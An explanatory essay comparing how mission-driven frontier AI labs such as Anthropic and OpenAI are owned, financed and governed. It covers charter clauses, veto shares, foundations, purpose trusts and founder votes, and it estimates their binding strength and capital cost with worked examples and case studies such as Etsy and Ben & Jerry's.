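# Control structures and financing of mission-driven frontier AI labs: charters, vetoes, foundations and trusts compared

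## How a frontier AI company is owned, controlled and financed

A frontier AI lab is an organisation that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of these labs claim a public mission as well as seeking profit. The charter of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of the prospectus for its stock-market listing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Each company has since raised more than a hundred billion dollars, and investors who supply that much money usually want some control over how it is used.

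A mission lock is any legal device that makes a company's stated purpose hard to change. Some locks depend on a mission guardian, a person or body with formal power to protect the mission against the wishes of investors. All mission locks modify the ordinary rules of company control, so those rules are explained first.

### Shares, votes and directors

A share of common stock gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote. The claim pays out as dividends, or as part of the price if someone buys the company. Each share usually carries one vote, so a person with 30% of the shares has a claim on 30% of the profits and casts 30% of the votes.

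Shareholders elect a board of directors instead of managing the company themselves. They also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the charter, the founding document that fixes the company's purpose and the rights of each class of share. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who appoints the other managers. At a lab, those managers decide which models to train, how long to test them and when to release them. Whoever holds a majority of the votes can therefore change these decisions, but only by replacing the directors first.

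Delaware, where most large American companies register, lets a company separate voting rights from claims on profit. Anthropic has done this to such an extent that an investor can own a large part of its future earnings and have almost no influence over it. Its Class A shares, the ones the public can buy, carry one vote each. Its Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, carry the same claim on profit but almost no votes. A trust holds Class T shares, which have no claim on profit but elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which also has no claim on profit but carries 50.1% of the votes on most other questions.

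Directors also owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise* (Thomas 2022) presents these duties as corporate law's response to investors' worry that managers will use their money for themselves. Directors must inform themselves properly before they decide, and they must put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary Delaware company, they must serve the interests of the corporation and its shareholders. Courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors with no personal stake in it, so a board has plenty of room to fund safety research if it can plausibly tie the spending to the company's long-run value. It has much less room to say openly that it will make shareholders poorer for the sake of the public.

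That discretion does little to protect a mission. A board may fund a safety project, but it or a later board may also cancel the project to raise profits without breaching its duty. Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC), by contrast, must by law balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs.

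### What venture investors ask for

A young company with little revenue pays its bills by selling new shares in a series of rounds. In each round, the company and its investors agree on a valuation, which determines how much of the company the new money buys. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a $110 billion investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the money arrived. The company was then worth $840 billion on paper, and the new money bought about 13% of it. Someone who owned 10% of OpenAI before the round would own about 8.7% afterwards, a reduction called dilution. After enough rounds, founders who started with all of the votes can end up with very few, unless the charter prevents this.

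Venture investors usually buy preferred stock, which gives them priority in payment and contractual rights to approve certain decisions. Suppose a fund pays $20 million for a fifth of a company. If the company later sells for $30 million, the fund takes its $20 million back first and everyone else divides the remaining $10 million. If the company sells for $500 million, the fund converts its preferred stock into common stock and takes a fifth of the proceeds, or $100 million. This protects the fund if the company does poorly, but it also means a modest sale can suit the fund while leaving founders and staff with little.

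Investors exercise control through the board. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that venture firms usually insist on board seats to reduce their risk, and that as a group they often hold most of the votes. They can then influence budgets, pay, the hiring and firing of senior managers, and whether to sell the company. In court cases the paper cites, the venture firm New Enterprise Associates came to hold more than 65% of one startup's stock and controlled its board, while at NetScaler another venture firm, Sequoia, ended up with 60% and the founder with 3%.

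Separately from any board seats, preferred stockholders commonly have the right to approve a sale of the company, the issue of shares that rank ahead of theirs, and changes to the charter. The right over charter changes matters a good deal to a mission-driven lab, because founders who want to add a mission lock after a funding round will probably need the agreement of the investors it would restrain. If they add it before the first round, they need only agree among themselves.

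Financing terms get harsher if the company performs poorly. Fan and Nguyen note that in a down round, where new shares sell at a lower valuation than before, earlier investors may have to give up their preferred status and accept a smaller stake, and the new investors may install their own board. A mission that depends on a sympathetic board is most at risk in a down round, when the company is least able to refuse investors' terms.

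Finally, a venture fund has to return money to its own backers, typically within about a decade. Because shares in a private company are hard to sell, the fund needs an exit, either a sale of the whole company or a listing on a stock exchange through an initial public offering (IPO). A sale gives the buyer control over the mission, while a listing brings in shareholders who may not know about it.

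These terms are customary but not fixed, and they depend on which side needs the other more. Fan and Nguyen describe venture firms competing so hard to get into AI companies that fear of missing out has grown "to irrational proportions". A lab that investors are competing to fund can refuse terms that an ordinary startup has to accept.

### Why frontier labs cannot live on donations

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. A charity covering the difference would have needed $21 billion in gifts that year and larger sums in the following years. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected that it would spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, and that $278 billion more cash would go out than come in (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute.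 July's deck says $856bn*). Its February target for computing was about $600 billion, though the two figures may not cover the same things, and the projected cash shortfall had shrunk since May.

Some of the spending is already under contract. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reports that OpenAI has committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres. To help pay for this, OpenAI added about two dozen investors to its February funding round, bringing it to $122 billion by March. In November it reportedly raised another $11 billion, with up to $9 billion more to follow, and it plans to list on the stock market in 2027.

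Anthropic has raised money on a similar scale. In May 2026, it raised $65 billion in its last private round, at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Six months later it went public in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. On the same day, it closed a private sale of $26.0 billion in non-voting shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

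Anthropic has committed to buy or lease $900.9 billion of goods and services, mostly computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, and $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Four quarters at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the commitments due in those twelve months, and the company must also pay salaries.

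Before its listing, Anthropic had raised about $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the prospectus. The capital is mostly a reserve for meeting the company's commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) explains that the reserve has to be large because Anthropic owes much of the money to its suppliers whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave at little or no notice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has said that ordering too little computing power sends customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave the company unable to pay.

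Donors could not provide such a reserve, and they probably would not want to, since most of it would sit in a bank to reassure suppliers. Investors will provide it because they expect to get it back with a profit. A lab can decline their money and keep its independence, but at present prices it would then have to give up training frontier models. Contracts and loans from suppliers can replace some of the equity, but they bring other obligations.

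### Mission drift and the case of Etsy

Mission drift is a company's gradual movement away from its stated purpose and towards whatever its owners or its market reward. It can happen without any formal decision to drop the mission.

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, opened in 2005 and set out "to reimagine commerce in ways that build a more fulfilling and lasting world". According to Thomas, staff accepted lower salaries than they could have had elsewhere because they believed in the company. Etsy also took tens of millions of dollars of venture capital, which meant it had to give its investors an exit. In April 2015 it listed on Nasdaq, raising $267 million (Lashinsky 2015, in *Etsy*) at a valuation of $1.78 billion (Elvidge).

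Etsy's management insisted that the company's mission would survive the listing, and for a time some evidence supported this. Etsy was a certified B Corp, a label that a nonprofit awards to businesses for their effect on workers, customers and the environment. Quartz counted it among the first B Corps to go public, and soon after the listing Etsy renewed its certification with an exceptionally high score.

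Etsy's shares were offered at $16, rose to about $30 as trading began, and fell to a low of $6.04 the following February, according to Elvidge. Its revenue growth slowed from 44% at the start of 2015 to 25% at the end of 2016 (Technical.ly, 2017). In May 2017 an investor named Wunder published letters that accused the board of overspending and urged it to cut costs and consider a sale. Within hours Etsy announced that it was laying off 80 people, about 8% of its staff, and that the board had dismissed Chad Dickerson, its longtime chief executive.

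Dickerson's successor was a former executive of eBay, one of the companies that Etsy had defined itself against. Investors were still pressing for higher profits at the time of the new chief executive's first earnings call that August, The Christian Science Monitor's *Can do-good ethos survive public ownership?* reported. Etsy shortened its mission statement to "keep commerce human". Management disbanded the team responsible for the company's social values, and users complained that mass-produced goods were flooding the site. Etsy let its B Corp certificate lapse rather than become a benefit corporation, which it had to do to keep the certificate. A benefit corporation's directors must consider its social mission when they make decisions.

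By September 2021 the share price had risen more than 2,100% since the change of chief executive, compared with 87% for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The new strategy cannot explain all of the rise, because the period includes the pandemic boom in online shopping. Still, the company had an ordinary board, which had fulfilled its ordinary duties.

People disagree about what went wrong, or whether anything did. Some of the critics Thomas cites blame the corporate structure, because managers who cared about the mission could not defend it once outsiders held the votes. Technical.ly quotes a more sympathetic view, that the social ethos was a business asset many investors failed to understand. On this view, it drew engineers away from Google and Facebook and attracted a distinctive crowd of buyers and sellers. If that is right, the board also gave up something valuable to shareholders.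 Etsy is not a test of mission locks, because it had none. Its certificate was a private label that it could give up at will, its directors had no legal duty to the mission, and no guardian stood between the board and impatient shareholders. The case shows that an unprotected mission can be lost quickly. At Etsy this happened about two years after the listing, and the board only had to replace the chief executive.

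### The families of options

Lawyers and founders have come up with five main ways of protecting a mission better than Etsy did:

- A charter clause writes the public purpose into the company's founding document, so that directors have a legal duty to take it into account.
- A veto share, or golden share, has little or no economic value but lets an independent holder block listed decisions, such as a sale of the company or a change of purpose.
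- Foundation ownership puts control of the business in the hands of a nonprofit that has no owners of its own.
- A purpose trust, which trustees run for a stated purpose and not for named beneficiaries, holds shares that carry power over the company, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does.
- Founder voting shares leave the founders with a majority of the votes after they have sold most of the claim on profit.

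A charter clause imposes a duty, which has little effect unless someone has both the standing and the motive to enforce it. A veto holder can block a decision but cannot make the company do anything, and a veto over sales and charter amendments would not have saved Dickerson's job. Foundations, trusts and founders with enough votes choose the decision-makers, so they can influence every question that comes before a board, including ones nobody foresaw when drafting the charter. The mission then also depends on the judgment of whoever does the choosing. These differences matter to investors too, so each structure has both a binding strength (how hard it is to abandon the mission when doing so would be profitable) and a capital cost (what the lab gives up in fundraising to have that structure).

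## Measuring how firmly a structure binds and what it costs in capital

Two labs can both be public benefit corporations with an independent guardian, yet one may be able to abandon its mission far more easily than the other. Six tests of binding strength reveal most of the differences, and one imaginary lab can illustrate them all. This lab has trained a model that its safety team considers dangerous. The chief executive wants to release the model, which would bring in $5 billion a year.

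### What the structure covers and what power it gives

A structure protects the mission only in the decisions it covers. If a foundation can veto only a sale of the imaginary lab or a change to its charter, it has no say over the release of a model, however secure its veto is. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board with authority over the brand's social mission and integrity. Unilever kept control of financial and operational decisions, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026).

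The two labs' oversight bodies also differ in reach. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that a safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic expects the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to deal with long-range matters, such as whether the company's leaders have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks. It does not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found no explicit rule in Anthropic's prospectus requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

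The next test is whether the structure imposes a duty, grants a veto or grants the right to appoint directors. If the imaginary lab's directors have only a duty to consider the public, they can still approve the release after discussing the danger and recording the discussion. A guardian with a veto over releases can stop this one, but cannot make the lab spend the next year fixing the model. A guardian who appoints the directors can replace them with people who will replace the chief executive, but this takes longer than a veto.

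A duty on its own is weak. The law permits a PBC's directors to sacrifice profit for the mission but rarely requires it, because courts defer to the way directors balance their duties, as they usually do with other board decisions. An informed and disinterested decision stands unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Fried and Reiter point out that directors may give profit a third of the weight, or a fifth, and that Anthropic's directors could also choose to put profit first every time.

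Appointing a majority of the board can also give less than full control. Before Anthropic's listing, the LTBT could appoint four of seven directors, or 57%. Some matters, set out in an unpublished agreement with investors, could require the approval of either 61% of the directors or one particular director, apparently the one elected by certain preferred stockholders. On those matters, the trust's four directors could block a decision but not make one alone.

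### Who can undo it and who can enforce it

Suppose the guardian blocks the release, and the charter lets holders of 75% of the shares remove the guardian. Founders who support the guardian own 30%, so the other shareholders have only 70% and can't remove it. A few funding rounds later, the founders own 20% and the others have the 80% they need. The guardian is now much less secure, even though the charter hasn't changed. Fried and Reiter saw this danger at Anthropic, where a supermajority of stockholders could end the trust's power through a failsafe provision, and new shares would dilute the co-founders who might resist.

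Who casts the votes also matters. Mowshowitz reads the October 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This risk differs from removal by outside investors because founders and employees may care more about the mission, but they are also the people the trust might need to restrain.

Some control structures are designed to change in strength over time, so any assessment of how firmly they bind needs a date. In the original design, the LTBT was to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

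Owners may also get around a guardian without voting to abolish the position. After Unilever spun off its ice cream business in 2025, the new owner of Ben & Jerry's amended the bylaws to add a nine-year term limit that counted past service. The limit disqualified the chair of the independent board and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. The departed directors challenged the changes in court, but by early 2026 only the owner's appointees remained on the board.

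Enforcement requires both legal standing and information. If the imaginary lab's directors approve the release after a briefing that leaves out the worst test results, somebody has to discover the omission and have the right to act on it. In an unlisted Delaware PBC, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over how directors balanced their duties. At OpenAI's February 2026 valuation of $840 billion, 2% was worth $16.8 billion, and shareholders with that much invested have little reason to sue because directors put profit ahead of the mission. Members of the public whom the model might harm cannot sue on this ground, because the directors owe them no duty. Attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose, but Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, means or political influence to do it well.

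OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened, and outsiders know even less than boards do. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to judge how well these companies are governed because they have to publish so little.

### Guardians and the pressure on them

If the imaginary lab's chief executive nominates the guardians, pays them in shares and decides each year whether to reappoint them, the guardians have strong reasons to let the release go ahead. Most of that pressure disappears if they instead receive a fixed fee, serve long terms and choose their own successors. But the lab then has no easy way to remove a lazy or reckless guardian.

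Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their successors in consultation with the company, though the founders helped select the first group. Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". At OpenAI, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business, and Aprill worries that the prospect of profit will sway them. The chair of the safety committee sits only on the nonprofit's board, which should help with the decisions that matter most for safety.

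Guardians who own no shares themselves can still have an interest in profit. OpenAI's foundation owned 26% of the business after the 2025 restructuring, and its directors decide which causes receive the foundation's money. Fried and Reiter note that blocking a profitable product would leave those directors with less to give away.

The last test is whether the structure survives a threat by staff or funders to leave. Suppose the guardian blocks the release. Most of the research staff then threaten to join a rival that has offered to match their pay, and the lab's largest investor says it will withhold its next payment. The guardian's legal power has not changed, but using it might now destroy the lab.

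Something close to this happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. About 700 of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board agreed to take Altman back. A lab could fail this test in the same way even if it passed all the others.

A large cash reserve helps against a threat from investors, but it does not stop employees from leaving. Pressure can also build slowly. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests testing whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

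### The four parts of capital cost

The most obvious cost of a mission lock is a lower share price, because investors may pay less for a company whose directors can choose to forgo profit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could cause some investors to discount Anthropic's stock. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that voting shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

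Investors may instead pay the full price and attach conditions. SoftBank made new funding for OpenAI conditional on the company replacing its capped-profit structure, which limited the total return an investor could receive. A condition like this can lower binding strength as well as raise the cost of capital, since the investor is asking the lab to remove part of the structure that binds it. A lab with a high reported valuation may therefore have weakened its guardian to get it.

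Other investors stay away. Marleen Vogelaar, who founded the company Ziel with a golden share, said finding willing investors took a lot of time and energy. According to a survey that Thomas cites, many investors disliked having no vote, and some worried about whether they would make a return. Losing investors can hurt a lab even if those who remain pay a fair price, because the lab has fewer alternatives when one of them makes a demand.

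The remaining cost is delay. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026) estimated that unresolved questions about the company's governance could add 60 to 90 days to the regulator's review. Anthropic filed confidentially on June 1, filed publicly on October 26 and listed on November 19, but those dates alone don't show how much of that time, if any, was spent on governance. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments due over twelve months, so about $17 billion would have come due during a 90-day delay. It had $131 billion in hand and could have waited, but a lab with two months of cash would have had to accept whatever terms it could get.

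### Calculating dilution and the price of an override

If a company is worth V before a funding round and raises an amount I, the new investors receive this share of it:

I / (V + I)

A company that raises $10 billion at a pre-money valuation of $90 billion gives up 10 / (90 + 10), or 10%, of its equity. If its mission lock caused investors to value it 20% lower, at $72 billion, raising the same $10 billion would mean giving up 10 / (72 + 10), or 12.2%. If the existing owners refused to give up more than 10%, the company could raise only $8 billion.

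The difference of 2.2 percentage points compounds over successive rounds. After five rounds, the original owners keep 59% of the company if each round sells 10%, and 52% if each sells 12.2%. The cost also depends on how much the lab raises. In OpenAI's $110 billion round, a 20% discount would have increased the new investors' stake from about 13.1% to 15.9%, and the extra stake would have been worth about $23 billion at the undiscounted price. A discount of any size causes no dilution if a company never sells new shares.

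The discount should roughly equal the probability that a guardian overrides investors, p, times the share of the company's value that investors would then lose, L. If investors expect a 5% chance of an override that destroys 40% of the value, the expected loss is 5% × 40% = 2%. They would then value the company in the first example at $88.2 billion instead of $90 billion, and their $10 billion would buy 10.2% instead of 10%. By this estimate, a guardian who rarely intervenes adds little to the cost of raising capital.

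The estimate depends on what the 5% means. If it is the annual chance of an override, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 40%, and the expected loss rises to about 16%. Nobody has good data for choosing between these figures. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies, Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose guardians can override investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit.

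The loss can also spread beyond the company. In 2021 the Ben & Jerry's board announced that it would stop sales in Israel by not renewing a local company's licence. During the dispute that followed, Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. Other events at Unilever may explain part of the fall, but an investor with a larger business to protect could still lose more than its whole stake.

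The product p × L also omits what guardians obtain by merely threatening to act. Fried and Reiter say that the Ben & Jerry's directors used their power to extract money for recipients they favoured. Managers may also drop profitable projects because they expect a guardian to object, and investors may demand extra compensation for a risk they cannot estimate, even if its average cost is low. But an override might prevent a disaster that would have cost shareholders more than the lost sales, which would make L negative and the guardian worth paying for.

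### Why the cost is hard to observe

Measuring a lock's cost directly would require two labs identical except for the lock, selling shares on the same day, and no such pair exists. OpenAI and Anthropic differ in products, staff, customers and growth as well as structure, so the gap between their valuations cannot be attributed to governance.

Strong demand for AI shares can also hide a discount. Suppose investors would accept a valuation of up to $1 trillion for an ordinary lab, but only $900 billion for the same lab with a strong guardian. The guardian lowers the highest valuation the founders can get by $100 billion. The founders sell shares at a valuation of $850 billion because they want to choose their investors. Buyers still ask for far more shares than are available, so the press wrongly reports that the guardian cost nothing. If demand weakens later, the discount may suddenly appear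 in the price.

Three kinds of evidence are still usable, of which contract terms are the most direct. SoftBank's condition shows that at least one large investor objected to a particular feature strongly enough to make its removal part of the deal. But the terms don't show what SoftBank would have paid if OpenAI had refused, and many contract terms are private.

Analysts can compare prices between a company with a lock and similar companies without one, or between share classes in the same company. Comparing classes is cleaner because both have a claim on the same business, but it will not work well at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the non-voting Class N shares generally convert into voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so outside buyers will seldom set a separate price for the non-voting shares.

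A market reaction is the change in a listed company's share price when news about its governance arrives. It can isolate the effect of a lock if the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens that day. Anthropic's listing makes it possible to collect this evidence for a frontier lab with a mission guardian. The effect is much harder to isolate in a dispute like Unilever's, which lasted years and during which the chief executive resigned and an activist investor arrived.

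Analysts' opinions are weaker evidence than any of these. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and expected the score to end up between 5.5 and 8.5, the widest range of any item in its scorecard. The range suggests that investors were uncertain about the structure, but it doesn't measure how much less they would pay.

### When a strong lock protects the wrong thing

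A structure can bind a lab firmly and still do harm. Suppose a lab's founders believe that no company should control powerful AI, so they write into the charter that the lab must publish every model for anyone to download. Five years later, its safety team concludes that criminals could use the newest model to make a biological weapon. If the charter binds the board only weakly, the board can keep the model private, but if it binds very firmly, the board has to publish. The mission's guardians can also go wrong, through bad judgment, vanity or attachment to an outdated idea of the mission.

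Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI harmed or endangered investors and also set back their own cause. After the Ben & Jerry's board tried to end sales in Israel, Unilever gave the local licensee the right to sell there permanently. At OpenAI, Altman returned, most of the directors left, and several of the more safety-minded researchers later departed to start competing companies. (Fried was himself an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.)

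These cases show that guardians can do damage, but they are weaker evidence about strong locks than they first appear, because the guardians lost each time. Unilever still controlled the commercial side of Ben & Jerry's and used that control to get around the board, and OpenAI's staff forced its directors to give way. Fried and Reiter call both sets of guardians fully insulated because investors had no vote to remove them, but by the six tests both structures had serious gaps. Guardians who can start a fight but not win it may be worse than either strong guardians or none. The motives at OpenAI are also disputed. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety.

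A way to correct mistakes is therefore worth having, even though it lowers binding strength. Shareholders can use Anthropic's failsafe against an unreasonable trustee, but the same voting threshold lets them use it against a reasonable one who is costing them money, which would defeat the trust's purpose. Even well-judged restraint at one lab may achieve little if its rivals build what it declines to build.

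### When a lock pays for itself

A lock may also reduce how much a lab needs to raise. Employees who believe in the mission may work for less, as Etsy's did, and some customers may prefer a supplier that is slower to take risks. If the lab in the earlier example raises its $10 billion at the 2% discount, the extra dilution costs the existing owners about $180 million. If 2,000 employees each accept $90,000 a year less because of the lock, the lab saves the same amount in one year, though the discount remains. But employees who own shares also have reason to want profit, and they may care less about a lock than about their pay.

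Patient investors might pay more for a company that cannot easily sell itself or abandon its purpose, but this probably depends on whom the restrictions bind. According to Thomas, managers fear that investors will divert the company from its mission, while investors fear that managers will neglect the mission and run the company for their own benefit. A veto over sales reassures managers but may worsen investors' fear by making managers harder to remove. A structure that also holds managers to the mission is more likely to attract people who invest because of that mission.

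A control structure that makes capital too expensive gives the company a reason to remove it, and the company will probably try when it most needs money. Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that if OpenAI struggles to list at a reasonable valuation because of its structure, it may ask the attorneys general to modify their 2025 agreement.

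## Mission clauses in the corporate charter

Founders can write a mission clause into the charter at almost no expense on the day they incorporate. Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) law matters most. *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (Dammann, 2024) reports that all nineteen PBCs whose shares traded publicly by the end of 2023 had registered in Delaware. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are also registered there.

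### What the statute requires

The current Delaware Code text, *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires a charter to state in its heading that the company is a public benefit corporation and to name at least one specific public benefit. The definition of a public benefit is so broad that almost anything useful qualifies. It covers any positive effect, or reduction in negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than the stockholders, including scientific and technological effects. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021) point out in *The Future or Fancy?* that an ordinary drug company already provides a medical benefit in this sense by selling medicine. A lab could probably qualify by promising to build useful AI.

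The directors must balance this benefit against the interests of stockholders and others, and courts usually accept their decision if the directors were informed and disinterested. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest. At the imaginary lab, a director with $50 million of shares could vote to release the dangerous model and still count as disinterested.

Directors who break the balancing rule will rarely owe damages. Delaware lets a charter waive directors' liability for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under the PBC statute, a failure to balance counts as neither if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise. Dammann compared 17 PBC charters with those of similar ordinary companies and found a liability waiver in every PBC charter. Dammann adds that shareholders often lose no money when a board neglects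 the mission, so they have no damages to claim.

The reporting duty is also light. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards the board has chosen to measure progress, the relevant facts, and the company's own assessment of how well it did. The company does not have to publish the statement or hire an outside assessor, although its charter or bylaws can require both. Stricter rules in other states have not helped much. Dorff and colleagues cite a survey in which only 8% of benefit corporations had produced the legally required report.

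Members of the public cannot sue to enforce the mission even when the charter names them as beneficiaries. Dammann explains that a city cannot sue a company for neglecting its stated purpose, even if that purpose is to develop the city's economy. Stockholders need 2% of the shares to sue or, once the company is listed, $2 million of shares if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made its duty far easier to enforce. At its last private valuation of $965 billion, plaintiffs would have needed $19.3 billion of stock. Now they need $2 million, which one rich employee or a small foundation could own. They would still have to overcome the courts' deference to directors, so their best chance is probably a case where the board never discussed the mission.

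### How a company enters and leaves the form

When Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute took effect in 2013, an ordinary company needed the approval of 90% of its outstanding shares to become a PBC. Delaware lowered this threshold to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority in 2020. The 2020 amendments also lowered the threshold for a PBC to become an ordinary company from two-thirds to a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). In addition, they removed appraisal rights, which had let stockholders who objected to a conversion demand cash for their shares. These rights may have deterred some companies from converting, according to the legal publisher JD Supra.

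The lower vote requirement makes the form easier to adopt and to abandon. Suppose founders who support a lab's mission hold 40% of the votes and all the other stockholders want to drop it. The others' 60% would have fallen short of the two-thirds required under the old rule, but it is enough now. The board must also approve the change, but holders of 60% of the votes can normally elect a board that will.

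A charter can restore the higher threshold. Only four of the nineteen listed PBCs required a supermajority to change their PBC status or stated benefit, although thirteen of the other fifteen required one to change other parts of their charters. Dammann suspects inexperience, because companies whose law firms had handled more of these listings tended to make stronger commitments. Investors may also have objected. A lab that wants a supermajority requirement should apply it to mergers as well as amendments, because a PBC can also give up its status by merging into an ordinary company. The law firm Faegre Drinker notes that the 2020 amendments lowered the required vote for both routes.

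Founders could go further than a supermajority requirement. A charter could treat a failure to balance interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. It could also require an annual public report with outside certification, or commit the company to paying the legal costs of stockholders who sue over the mission. None of the nineteen charters made such suits easier. Terms like these would probably deter some good directors. In a listed lab, they would also give anyone with $2 million of shares a way to harass the board, even over decisions that served the mission well.

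### What the clause changes: Twitter's board and a high offer

Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022 illustrates the clause's main practical use. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, discussed the example with the Associated Press in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on users and the public against the price.

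A 2010 Delaware ruling supports this reading of ordinary corporate law. The founders of the classified-advertising site Craigslist had adopted a takeover defence to preserve its community-minded culture, and eBay, a minority shareholder, sued. In a passage that Dorff and colleagues quote, the court held that directors cannot use such a defence to protect a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization". An ordinary board can still refuse a high bid if it honestly believes that its own plan will be worth more. But Twitter's directors would have needed a financial reason to refuse, and their advisers' figures suggested that the bid was worth more than the company's own plan.

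The clause would similarly let the directors of the imaginary lab give up $5 billion a year and cite the danger to the public as their reason, without having to point to lawsuits or damage to the brand. It would help them most when the harm would fall on people who could never make the company pay for it.

None of this requires a board to refuse a sale. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have considered the public's interests and still sold to Musk. A charter can be stricter than the statute, but few are. OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

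Shareholders who want more profit can also replace a board that gives it up for the mission. Dammann points out that a PBC that sacrifices a lot of profit becomes an attractive target for a hostile buyer. Suppose spending on the mission lowers a company's market value from $100 billion to $80 billion. A buyer who acquires 51% of the shares at a 10% premium pays $44.9 billion. If the buyer then ends the PBC status and the spending, and the value returns to $100 billion, the stake is worth $51 billion, a profit of about $6 billion. The buyer's potential profit grows with the amount the board gives up for the mission. The mission clause alone would not obstruct such a purchase at Anthropic, but the founders' votes and the trust's power over the board do.

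### xAI's exit and Anthropic's new wording

xAI, Musk's AI company, used Nevada's version of the form for about a year. It adopted the form in 2023 and gave its purpose as creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". This is almost word for word the definition of a general public benefit in the model law that many states follow, so it revealed nothing about what xAI in particular would do. Nevada also required an outside assessment and a published report each year, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

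xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in May 2024 without announcing it, according to state records cited in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its founding mission. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form, which suggests that outsiders were not watching closely. If a company can drop the status this quietly, employees and customers should not put much weight on its decision to adopt it.

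Anthropic has kept the form but changed its purpose. Charter documents quoted by Willison (2026) show that in 2021 the company promised to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions replaced this with "for the long term benefit of humanity". The newer wording probably gives directors more room for caution, since delaying a useful technology may benefit people in the long term even if it deprives them today. But directors could also use it to justify building a dangerous system quickly, before a less careful rival does, and a court would struggle to find that the clause required either course.

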